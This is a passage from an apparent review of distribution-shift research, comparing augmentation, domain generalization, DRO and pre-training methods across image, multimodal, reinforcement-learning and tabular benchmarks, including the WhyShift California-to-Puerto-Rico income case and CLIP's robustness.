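The next table shows the accuracy of four networks on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. The low-pass network was trained without noise, but a filter in front of it removed fine detail from its input. AutoAugment applies a varied mix of image transformations that its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images.

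| Test images | Ordinary | Noise training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Altered contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Like noise training, the filter improved results on noise and blur but worsened them on fog and contrast. This supports the explanation, because the only thing the filter shares with noise training is that it discourages the use of fine detail. Yin and colleagues also added disturbances of chosen frequencies to the test images. At the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one, but at high frequencies the noise-trained network did far better.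 The averages in the last row hide these differences. Noise training improves the average by 5.6 points, even though it does 18 points worse in fog.

The explanation works less well for low-frequency shifts such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, where natural images carry most of their information. An augmentation that matches a shift in one statistic can therefore still reduce accuracy on that shift.

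AutoAugment, however, beat ordinary training on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding wave patterns to a varied set of augmentations made a model less sensitive in every frequency range. So the trade-off between noise and fog is not inevitable, and a broad augmentation can be nearly universal within this family of corruptions. The family is a favourable case because none of these corruptions changes the correct label. Even there, Yin and colleagues found that the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

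### Do rankings change with the shift?

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. The study created three shifts in each dataset. In the first, a nuisance such as colour was correlated with the label in training but not in testing. In the second, some values of the nuisance were rare in training, and in the third, some were missing.

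CycleGAN was the most consistent method under spurious correlation. It is a network that learns to redraw an image with a different nuisance value, such as the same tissue with another hospital's stain. When some values were rare, pre-training on ImageNet did best. When values were missing, pre-training and standard augmentation did best, but not on every dataset. Augmentation or DANN worked best on tissue slides, and changing the network architecture worked best on wildlife photographs.

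Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Wiles and colleagues concluded that the field had made progress over ERM. But most of that progress came from pre-training and augmentation, and specialised domain generalisation algorithms rarely did much better than simple augmentation. The right augmentation also varied by dataset, with random colour changes essential on two datasets of simple coloured objects and harmful on tissue slides.

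Knowing the type of shift was not enough to predict the outcome. In a dataset of coloured shapes, every method worked perfectly when the task was to name the colour of shapes missing from training, but not when it was to name the shape of objects in new colours. Wiles and colleagues recommend algorithms that can use information about the shift when it is available, rather than one algorithm for every possible shift. They add that nobody can tell from the dataset alone which method will be best.

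Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured the shifts before comparing methods. Let z stand for features that do not determine the label, such as the background, with density p in the source and q in the target. The set S contains feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T contains values that occur in both. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

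$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier is trained on daytime photographs and used only on nighttime ones, the diversity shift in time of day is 1. If half the target photographs are from the daytime, it is 0.25. Suppose instead that half of the photographs in both source and target are taken indoors, and that from source to target the share of cats falls from 90% to 10% among indoor animals and rises from 10% to 90% among outdoor animals. The diversity shift is then 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8.

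Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities by training a network to tell source from target and examining the features it used. Most datasets had mainly one kind of shift. They then tested ERM and 15 other algorithms on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each where it trailed by more than that. The table gives the scores for five methods, followed by their accuracy on the three correlation datasets. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and NICO of animals and vehicles in different settings.

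| Method | Diversity score | Correlation score | Coloured digits | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

No algorithm scored above ERM on both kinds of shift. MMD did better than ERM on diversity shift and worse on correlation shift, while VREx and Group DRO did the reverse. This pattern gives only limited support to shift-specific methods because the margins are small. The positive scores of VREx and Group DRO come entirely from the coloured digits, an artificial dataset for which Ye and colleagues chose the hyperparameters using target data. No algorithm beat ERM by more than 0.3 points on CelebA or 2.2 points on NICO. Ye and colleagues concluded that the algorithms of the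 time were still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found a larger difference between shifts. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and measured worst-group accuracy. In the main comparison, the algorithms had no group labels, so those that needed groups used classes instead. Existing algorithms consistently beat ERM on datasets with spurious correlations or unbalanced classes. They made little difference when some attributes were rare, and did worse than ERM when attributes were missing from the training data.

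To find out why, Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and rebalanced the training data for one part at a time. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Main shift in the dataset | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Unbalanced classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
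| Missing attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under a spurious correlation, ERM seems to learn useful features but to weight them badly. A network that has learned to detect both birds and backgrounds needs only a new final layer that gives less weight to the background. Rebalancing the training data cannot help when an attribute is missing from it, because there are no examples to give more weight to.

DFR, an algorithm that retrains a model's final layer, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. On one BREEDS task, it lowered accuracy from 27.7% to 26.3%. Its largest loss on any of the 12 datasets was 2.6 points. DFR therefore helps with particular shifts, but by this measure a developer who doesn't know the shift risks little by using it. Yang and colleagues warn that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended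 to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong.

They also found a partial answer to the tuning problem in DomainBed, which is to choose the training checkpoint with the best accuracy on its worst class. On six datasets, worst-group accuracy was then an average of 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. Selecting by worst-class accuracy requires class labels but no group labels.

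### Comparisons from 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on three tasks: recognising actions in video, diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, and judging sentiment from speech, faces and text. In the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, the domains are different kitchens, and in HAC they are humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same actions.

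The next table gives average accuracy on unseen domains for ERM, three of the specialised methods, and a model trained on the target domain. The action-recognition results are for video with sound.

| Method | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
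| GMP | 62.6% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 62.4% |
| Trained on target | 71.1% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal and conclude that no method is consistently best. Rankings do vary a great deal between datasets. MBCD came first on EPIC-Kitchens and last on motor faults, where GMP came second. But "marginal" understates some of the gains. The best method gained 5 points on EPIC-Kitchens, which is 45% of the gap between ERM and the model trained on the target, and 8 points on motor faults, which is 28% of the gap. On HAC, the best gain covered only 8% of the gap.

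A method can also outperform ERM in every test without being the best method in any of them. MOOSA, which adds tasks such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs that Dong and colleagues tested with several source domains. So did CMRF and JAT. These methods come from research on combining inputs, so part of their advantage may come from better fusion of sound and video rather than better handling of the shift.

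Corrupting the inputs changed the ranking of the methods again. On HAC, blurring the video lowered every method's score by 8 to 13 points, while adding wind noise to the sound usually lowered it by 1 to 4. SimMMDG fell from second on clean data to seventh under corruption, while MOOSA stayed first. Removing the sound lowered scores by at most about 3 points, but removing the video lowered them by 37 to 44. Large pre-trained models were no more consistent across datasets, since the best version of CLIP scored 91% on HAC and 33% on EPIC-Kitchens without training on either.

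Similar comparisons exist for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by which of five components changes. Take a warehouse robot as an example:

- Initial state: the robot starts its shift in a different part of the building.
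- Observation: dirt on the camera changes what the robot sees.
- Policy implementation: a worn motor carries out the robot's commands incorrectly.
- Transition dynamics: the floor is wet, so the same movement takes the robot further.
- Reward: the company starts to value speed more than careful handling.

Wibowo and colleagues changed components of Gridworld, a simple simulated grid that an agent has to navigate, while three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) continued to learn. They measured each agent's immediate loss of performance and how far and how fast it recovered. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed, and none was best throughout. The experiment shows, though only in a very small world, that robustness to one change does not imply robustness to another. Because all three algorithms are general-purpose, it does not test whether a method designed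 for changes to a particular component would do better.

Benchmarks with more complex control tasks show similar results. Wibowo and colleagues cite RL-ViGen (2023), which varies appearance, lighting, camera angle, scene layout and the agent's body, and found no method that was best across all tasks and categories. They also cite Robust-Gymnasium (2025), which disrupts observations, rewards, actions or the environment, and exposed serious weaknesses in the methods tested. A robot that copes with new lighting may therefore still fail when its camera moves or its motors wear. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that anyone who calls a control method robust name the components and changes tested.

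### Mismatched methods or weak ones?

These results have two common explanations. One is that methods work on the shifts they suit, but benchmarks mostly test them on others. The other is that most methods help little on any shift, so ERM with good augmentation is the real universal baseline.

Both explanations predict the DomainBed averages. Mismatched methods would have gains and losses that cancel out over several datasets, while weak methods would have no gains. A change in rankings does not distinguish between the explanations either, because rankings of equally weak methods also change by chance.

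Large reversals are better evidence for mismatch. Training with noise gained 25 points on grainy images and lost 18 on foggy ones, and Yin and colleagues could explain why. The results of Yang and colleagues also suggest mismatch, since rebalancing the classifier helped greatly with two kinds of shift and not at all with the others.

The best evidence that a method is weak is its failure on the kind of shift it was designed for. IRM and VREx are meant to resist spurious correlations, but neither clearly beat ERM on CelebA or NICO in tests by Ye and colleagues. Group DRO did no better, though it may have lacked information about which groups matter. In DomainBed it reweights whole domains, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had it reweight groups defined by both bird type and background.

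The methods that Santurkar, Yang and their colleagues tried all made little difference for subgroups missing from the training data. The methods may be weak here too, or the training data may not contain enough information for any method to succeed. The human annotators in BREEDS did well with the same example images, but they could also draw on a lifetime of seeing other things.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by predicting which method should win on which shift, then running every method on every shift. If mismatch is the explanation, methods should show clear gains over ERM on the shifts they match, and no gains or losses elsewhere. If weakness is the explanation, they should show no clear gains even on matching shifts. A method that beat ERM by a useful margin on nearly every shift would be evidence against both explanations. AutoAugment and MOOSA are modest examples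 within their own fields.

Such an experiment would also need to give every method the same group labels and augmentation, and to choose hyperparameters without target data. Otherwise a gain might come from the extra information rather than the method. The cleanest comparison is between a correct and an incorrect version of the same method, because both receive the same labels. Kaur and colleagues made this comparison with toys under different lighting, and the right constraint helped far more than the wrong one. That result favours the mismatch explanation, but they had built the shift themselves and tuned on data that resembled the target. None of the comparisons above included such a test on a natural shift with tuning that a developer could copy.

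## Do robust methods help on real tabular data?

The comparisons above mostly used images, video or sound, but banks, hospitals and public agencies keep much of their data in tables. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong based their case for shift-specific methods on tabular data, using a benchmark named WhyShift.

The study's numbers differ between versions. In the 2023 conference paper, Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods on 5 datasets, in more than 86,000 configurations (a configuration is a method with one set of hyperparameters). The July 2024 revision, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has 60,000 configurations on 5 datasets. The August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 8 datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Both revisions conclude that robust methods did no better than ordinary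 ones.

The 2023 version has three tasks from the US census: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether someone has moved house in the past year, and whether a low-income person has public health insurance. The other two are predicting whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes and whether a road accident causes a long delay. Most of the shifts are from one state or city to another.

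### Missing columns

Two people with the same entries in all nine columns of the income table can live in places with different wages and industries, so their chances of earning more than $50,000 differ. The same problem arises with the rents in Manhattan and Pittsburgh. Liu and colleagues expect it to be rare in photographs unless the labels are very noisy.

Older tabular benchmarks mostly lacked such shifts and usually compared demographic groups instead. Liu and colleagues took five of these datasets, trained a model on the largest group in each (white men, for example) and tested it on the smallest (non-white women). The relative regret was small in all five, so a robust method had little to improve.

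That may explain why Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) found that tree ensembles held up well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness. Their paper, *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets. A tree ensemble, such as XGBoost, LightGBM or a random forest, combines many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns.

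### How much of the loss comes from Y|X-shift

Liu and colleagues used DISDE, the method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, to split each drop in accuracy into a part due to X-shift and a part due to Y|X-shift. They looked at pairs where an XGBoost model lost more than 8 points. Y|X-shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, and for over 60% of the drop in 70.2%.

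The paper's introduction and Namkoong's talks give a different figure, 80% of 169 pairs with a large loss. But 169 is the total number of pairs in the main settings, including those with small losses, so the appendix percentages are the ones to use.

The result also depends heavily on the task. The appendix lists 22 settings, each with one task and one source, and counts the pairs that lost more than 5 points. In the 12 census settings where the shift was between states, Y|X-shift caused most of the drop in 255 of 283 pairs. In the accident data, Y|X-shift dominated in all 7 pairs with Texas as the source, but X-shift dominated in 5 of 7 pairs from Florida and 8 of 11 from Minnesota. X-shift also dominated in both settings where the shift was over time. The finding is strong for shifts between American states in census data, but much weaker for tabular data in general.

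The size of a Y|X-shift also depends on which columns the table includes. The same two populations can have a large Y|X-shift in one table and a small one in another that records more about each person.

### Does source accuracy still predict target accuracy?

In the 2023 version, Liu and colleagues ran 200 configurations of each of the 22 methods on seven selected shifts and plotted target accuracy against source accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a straight line through the points. The table also gives the best XGBoost model's loss of accuracy.

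| Shift | Points lost | Share due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

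Accuracy on the line holds fairly well for the two shifts that are mostly X-shift, and poorly for most of the others. A developer who picks the configuration with the best source accuracy will know little about how it ranks in Puerto Rico.

The pattern is rough, though. The taxi shift is entirely a Y|X-shift, yet its R² is far higher than that of the accident shift, which is 60% Y|X-shift. Only two cases are mostly X-shift, and the researchers constructed the clearer one by sampling Californians so that the younger of two age groups made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target.

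Results are more favourable on TableShift, another benchmark, which has 15 classification tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares 19 types of model and finds a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. Source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy.

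The two results are compatible. WhyShift fits a separate line for each shift, so its R² measures how well source accuracy ranks configurations on one target. Some tasks are easier than others in both source and target, which raises any correlation computed across many tasks. The role of label frequencies is harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' account, because a label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. DISDE would then classify the label shift as a Y|X-shift, although it may need a much simpler remedy than a missing column does.

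### Model class and tuning mattered more than the DRO set

No type of method performed best on all seven shifts. When Liu and colleagues chose hyperparameters on held-out source data, the DRO methods did well on the moving-house, taxi-ride and constructed age shifts, but fell behind on the other four. The methods' rankings changed even between targets with the same task and source.

Tree ensembles had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven settings. Their accuracy fell about as much from source to target as that of other models, so their advantage probably came from a better fit to the source. Applying methods that rebalance the data or enforce fairness on top of XGBoost did not clearly improve on XGBoost alone.

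Two features of this design worked against DRO. The DRO methods all used neural networks, so a comparison with XGBoost can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the model. Group DRO used sex as its group label in the census tasks and hour of the day in the traffic tasks, and neither label carries much information about how states differ. The experiment is a fair test of DRO as a universal method, but it provides little evidence about DRO with a well-chosen uncertainty set.

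A later analysis of 10,000 DRO models, which Namkoong presented in the 2024 talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, related each model's target accuracy to its model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the distance and radius that define its uncertainty set, the hyperparameter selection method and the share of Y|X-shift. Model class mattered most. The effect of the uncertainty set varied across prediction tasks, and DRO was unreliable even when measured by accuracy in the worst state. Both revisions of the study also report that model class and hyperparameter selection affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did.

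DRO is especially hard to tune because, as Li and colleagues note, training data alone offer no principled way to set the radius. On the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues tried three rules for choosing settings using only source data: best average accuracy, smallest gap between subgroups, and best accuracy on the worst subgroup. The results hardly differed. When they chose by accuracy on target data instead, both DRO and the tree ensembles improved substantially, but the rebalancing methods did not. DRO therefore performs poorly partly because tuning on source data misses good settings.

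Namkoong also compared DRO's worst-case distributions with real ones. A DRO model trained on California was far less accurate on its worst-case distribution than ordinary models are in actual states. He also trained LightGBM and XGBoost on the worst-case distribution from KL-DRO, which uses one of the f-divergences. On the insurance task, accuracy rose in the worst of 50 target states but fell sharply across the states, because the models had been trained for a population unlike any real one.

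Outliers are another possible cause, as they were on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. But WhyShift included outlier-resistant versions of two DRO methods, and DRO as a group still had no consistent advantage.

### Evidence from other tables

Other studies mostly agree. *Wild-Tab* (2023) tested ten robust methods on tabular regression, where the outcome is a number, and found that ERM performed about as well as the best of them.

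*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) examined methods that rely on the features that cause the outcome. In theory, the probability of the outcome given all of its direct causes stays the same across domains. On the many tabular datasets in the study, it was not feasible to improve predictions in new domains with causal techniques. The study attributes this to assumptions that such tables are unlikely to meet. The missing columns that produce Y|X-shifts can violate these assumptions, because the probability is no longer guaranteed to stay the same if a table omits even one direct cause.

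More recent results are less uniform. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods that are not given the true group labels and reports their average results over five tables.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
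| CVaR-DRO | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| χ²-DRO | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| KL-DRO | 69.0% | 43.2% |

χ²-DRO, which uses another f-divergence, protected the worst group best, with a gain of 3.1 points over the plain network and 1.8 over XGBoost. It gave up 2 to 3 points of mean accuracy in return. That is a real benefit for someone who cares about the worst group, though switching to XGBoost improved both numbers at once. KL-DRO shows how erratic the choice of divergence can be. Its worst-group accuracy was almost 10 points above the plain network's on the dataset named Shoppers, and 9 points below on the one named Default.

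*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a better result for DRO. It tests house-price models trained on eastern California and used to predict prices in the west, with a gap between the two areas. ERM had a mean absolute error of about $127,000, and four standard DRO methods did about the same, with errors from $123,000 to $130,000. A new uncertainty set, designed for targets that include cases unlike the sample, reduced the error to $107,000 and had the smallest errors on the worst-predicted 2% of houses. Hyperparameters were chosen using only source data, split into geographical blocks, and a developer could do the same. This is one shift in one dataset, but it is evidence that the shape of the uncertainty set can matter, contrary to the general finding of WhyShift.

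### From California to Puerto Rico

To illustrate their alternative approach, Liu and colleagues trained an income classifier on 20,000 people from California. Its accuracy was 81.4% there and 71.8% in Puerto Rico. They report the drop as 10.3 points, although these figures differ by 9.6. Using DISDE, they attributed 89% of the drop to Y|X-shift.

They next looked for the people for whom P(Y|X) had changed most. Such a comparison makes sense only for kinds of people who live in both places. The method therefore gives each row a weight, where p and q are the densities of its inputs in the source and the target:

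$$w_P(x) \propto \frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad w_Q(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Suppose some kind of person is four times as common in the Californian data as in the Puerto Rican. Each Californian row of that kind gets a weight of 0.2 and each Puerto Rican row a weight of 0.8, after which both samples contain equally much of it. Kinds of people who are rare in either place count for little. The search then runs as follows:

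1. Train a classifier to tell Californian rows from Puerto Rican ones, and compute the weights from its probabilities.
2. Fit one income model to the weighted Californian rows and another to the weighted Puerto Rican rows.
3. For each person, take the difference between the two models' predictions.
4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference. Its branches end in groups that a few rules describe, so a person can read off where the models disagree.

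With XGBoost as the income classifier, the tree picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With a neural network, it picked out college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35.5 hours a week, in any occupation. The two groups overlap, but which group the tree picks out depends on the classifier.

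Neither tree includes language. Liu and colleagues thought of it because these jobs need good communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The census survey has a question on English proficiency, but the income table had left it out. When they added it as a column and retrained the models, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and target accuracy improved for all 22 methods.

The same column did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, where nearly everyone speaks English and language can hardly explain lower incomes. Whether the column helps therefore depends on the target as well as the source.

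#### Was language the whole problem?

The improved model still does worse than a very simple rule. In the Puerto Rican data, 89.4% of people earn less than $50,000, compared with 58.9% in California. Predicting "below" for everyone in Puerto Rico would therefore beat the original model by 18 percentage points of accuracy and the improved one by about 10. The best possible error is at most 10.6%, so the original model's relative regret is at least 166%. With the new column, it is still around 90%.

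The change in label frequencies also suggests a simpler remedy. If high earners had the same mix of characteristics in both places, and so did low earners, this would be a pure label shift. The developer would then need only one number, the share of high earners in Puerto Rico. The odds of a high income are about 0.70 in California and 0.12 in Puerto Rico, so the correction divides each person's odds by 5.9. Someone with a 70% chance of a high income under the Californian model would get 28%. The assumption is surely not exactly true, since language matters too, but the corrected model would be a better baseline for judging the new column than the uncorrected one.

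The rule is still not a good classifier, because it never identifies a high earner. For this reason, WhyShift also reports macro-F1, a score that weights each class equally. The case is good evidence that a missing column can greatly reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that the improved model is fit for use in Puerto Rico.

#### Where to spend 250 labels

The second remedy was to collect data. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the 20,000 from California and trained five ordinary models: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost. They drew the 250 either from the whole population or only from the group that the tree had identified. Sampling only from that group raised accuracy more, and it also gave stable improvements in trials with 100, 200 and 300 people.

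The total number of labels needed is higher than 250, because the search for the group needs labelled target data of its own. LightGBM and XGBoost overfitted in the second step of the search when there were few target rows, so Liu and colleagues used a random forest there instead. They warn that collecting more data on a vulnerable group can raise problems of privacy and exploitation.

### Shifts over time

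Most deployed models face shifts over time, even if they stay in one place. WhyShift has one task that tests this, which trains on insurance data from 2010 and tests on data from 2014, 2017 and 2021, separately for New York and California. In every year when accuracy fell by more than 5 points, X-shift caused most of the drop. But each state had only two such years, so this is weak evidence that changes over time tend to be X-shifts.

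*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large American online retailer with a model that predicted which customers would leave. After a marketing campaign, the model did much worse on the newly acquired customers. Both kinds of shift had occurred, because the new customers differed from the old ones and similar customers also behaved differently. The company learned this only months later, when it could see who had left. A developer in this position has no recent labels for diagnosing the shift before it does damage.

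Benchmarks have begun to account more for changes over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift, which mostly tests shifts between domains, with the newer benchmark TabReD. TabReD is based on the argument that all tabular data are temporal and that developers should train on earlier rows and test on later ones, especially in industry, where tables have many columns and visible timestamps. A random split would put rows from the same week in both training and test data, hiding the shift the model will face in use.

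Some methods for handling shifts over time try to make the model more robust without modelling the shift, for example by averaging several networks. Others build in an assumption about how the data change. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) takes the second approach. It pretrains a network on many synthetic datasets generated by causal models, while a second model changes the causal relations over time. The network then takes an entire real training table as input and predicts the new rows in one pass, without further training. According to the paper, no earlier tabular method had consistently beaten ordinary supervised learning, which ignores such shifts. The method is shift-specific in a broad sense, because it assumes that change over time follows patterns like the synthetic ones but does not require the developer to specify which columns will change.

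### Better data or better algorithms?

Liu and colleagues argue from these results that algorithms must fit the shift. However, their strongest positive results came from adding a column and rows to the data, not from changing the algorithm. The English column helped all 22 methods, so it gave no reason to prefer one of them. The same evidence could also support using a well-tuned tree ensemble for every shift and spending the money on understanding the data and collecting what each shift requires.

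This reading fits the negative results at least as well. If algorithms had to match the shift, some robust method should win clearly on the shifts it suits, but none did so reliably in WhyShift. However, most of these methods received no useful information about the shift, so the benchmark could not measure how much a well-matched method would gain.

The choice of examples limits the argument further. Liu and colleagues selected the seven main shifts from 169 pairs to cover a wide range of Y|X-shifts. They call the Puerto Rico case a vignette, not a rigorous analysis. California to Oregon appears among the seven as an accident shift with 60% due to Y|X-shift, although X-shift dominated in most of the pairs from California that had a sizeable loss. The 2023 version has no medical data, and each source and target is a single state, city or year.

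The 2024 talk comes closer to testing the claim about algorithms. In the insurance task, Namkoong first measured which relationships changed between Nebraska and Louisiana, and found the largest shift in the link between income and insurance. He then compared DRO methods whose uncertainty sets allowed only the outcome and selected columns to change. He did the same for the constructed age shift, restricting the sets to the columns that differed most between age groups. In both trials, performance varied a great deal with the columns he selected. A set built from the observed shift can therefore do better than one built for mathematical convenience, but the developer needs target data to choose the columns, and a poor choice can remove the benefit.

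Wang's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Foundations for Diagnostics and Efficiency in Data-Driven Optimization* (June 2026), presents WhyShift as a tool for diagnosing methods, then develops optimisation algorithms that exploit the structure of particular problems. Wang reports significant gains over general-purpose methods in accuracy with limited data and in computing time. These gains apply more to decision problems with complex costs than to the census tasks, where a tailored algorithm still has to beat a tuned tree ensemble.

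## Does large-scale pre-training protect against every shift?

Pre-training is the main alternative to both tailored algorithms and worst-case training. A developer trains a model on a large general dataset, or downloads a pre-trained one, and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the source data. This requires no information about the shift, so pre-training would be a universal method if it helped against every kind of shift.

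### The case for broad pre-training

The best evidence comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions by training on 400 million image-caption pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. This use is called zero-shot because the model isn't trained on labelled images for the task.

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, years of work on training algorithms had not improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles against random backgrounds. CLIP was more robust on both, and on sketches and artistic renditions.

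*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a comparison between CLIP and an ordinary network whose training stopped when it reached CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. The ordinary network got steadily worse as the test images became less like ImageNet, while CLIP remained fairly accurate, so CLIP's advantage does not come only from higher ImageNet accuracy. Wiles and colleagues also found pre-training to be one of the most dependable methods in their comparison.

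### Diversity, similarity or size?

CLIP differed from earlier models in the size of its training set, the kinds of images it was trained on, and its use of captions, text prompts and a different loss function. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* tested separately whether each difference explained CLIP's robustness. The researchers recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the images with their captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both models had about the same target accuracy as other ImageNet models with equal source accuracy, so the captions added no effective robustness.

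They also ran the reverse test on 15 million captioned images from the web. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. It performed about as well as a model trained in CLIP's way. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size as the explanation, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That left the variety of the images. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use varied web images that nobody had labelled.

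*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) considers the rival explanation that the web already contains images like those in the tests. If CLIP was trained on thousands of sketches, a test set of sketches does not measure how it handles an unfamiliar kind of image. Outsiders cannot check this directly because OpenAI has not released the training data.

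The two explanations may partly describe the same effect. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) measured how closely each test scan resembled its nearest neighbour in the training set. More diverse training sets contained closer neighbours, and models trained on those sets reconstructed the test scans better. To the extent that diversity helps by providing closer neighbours, pre-training protects against the shifts its data cover.

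Later studies also link robustness to varied pre-training data, though they measure different things. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) kept the number of images at 450,000 and found that more variety within each class made models more robust to imbalanced data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) compared models pre-trained on tissue slides, the largest of which was more than 1,000 times the size of the smallest. The correlation between model size and robustness ranged from 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset. The study attributes robustness mainly to architecture and varied pre-training data, although a correlation of 0.55 suggests that size may also matter.

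### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked which failures pre-training can prevent, and began with a case simple enough for a proof. A logistic regression model has one weight per feature and predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of $w^\top x$. Fine-tuning minimises

$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right)$$

by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

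$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_i \frac{y_i\, x_i}{1 + e^{y_i w_t^\top x_i}}$$

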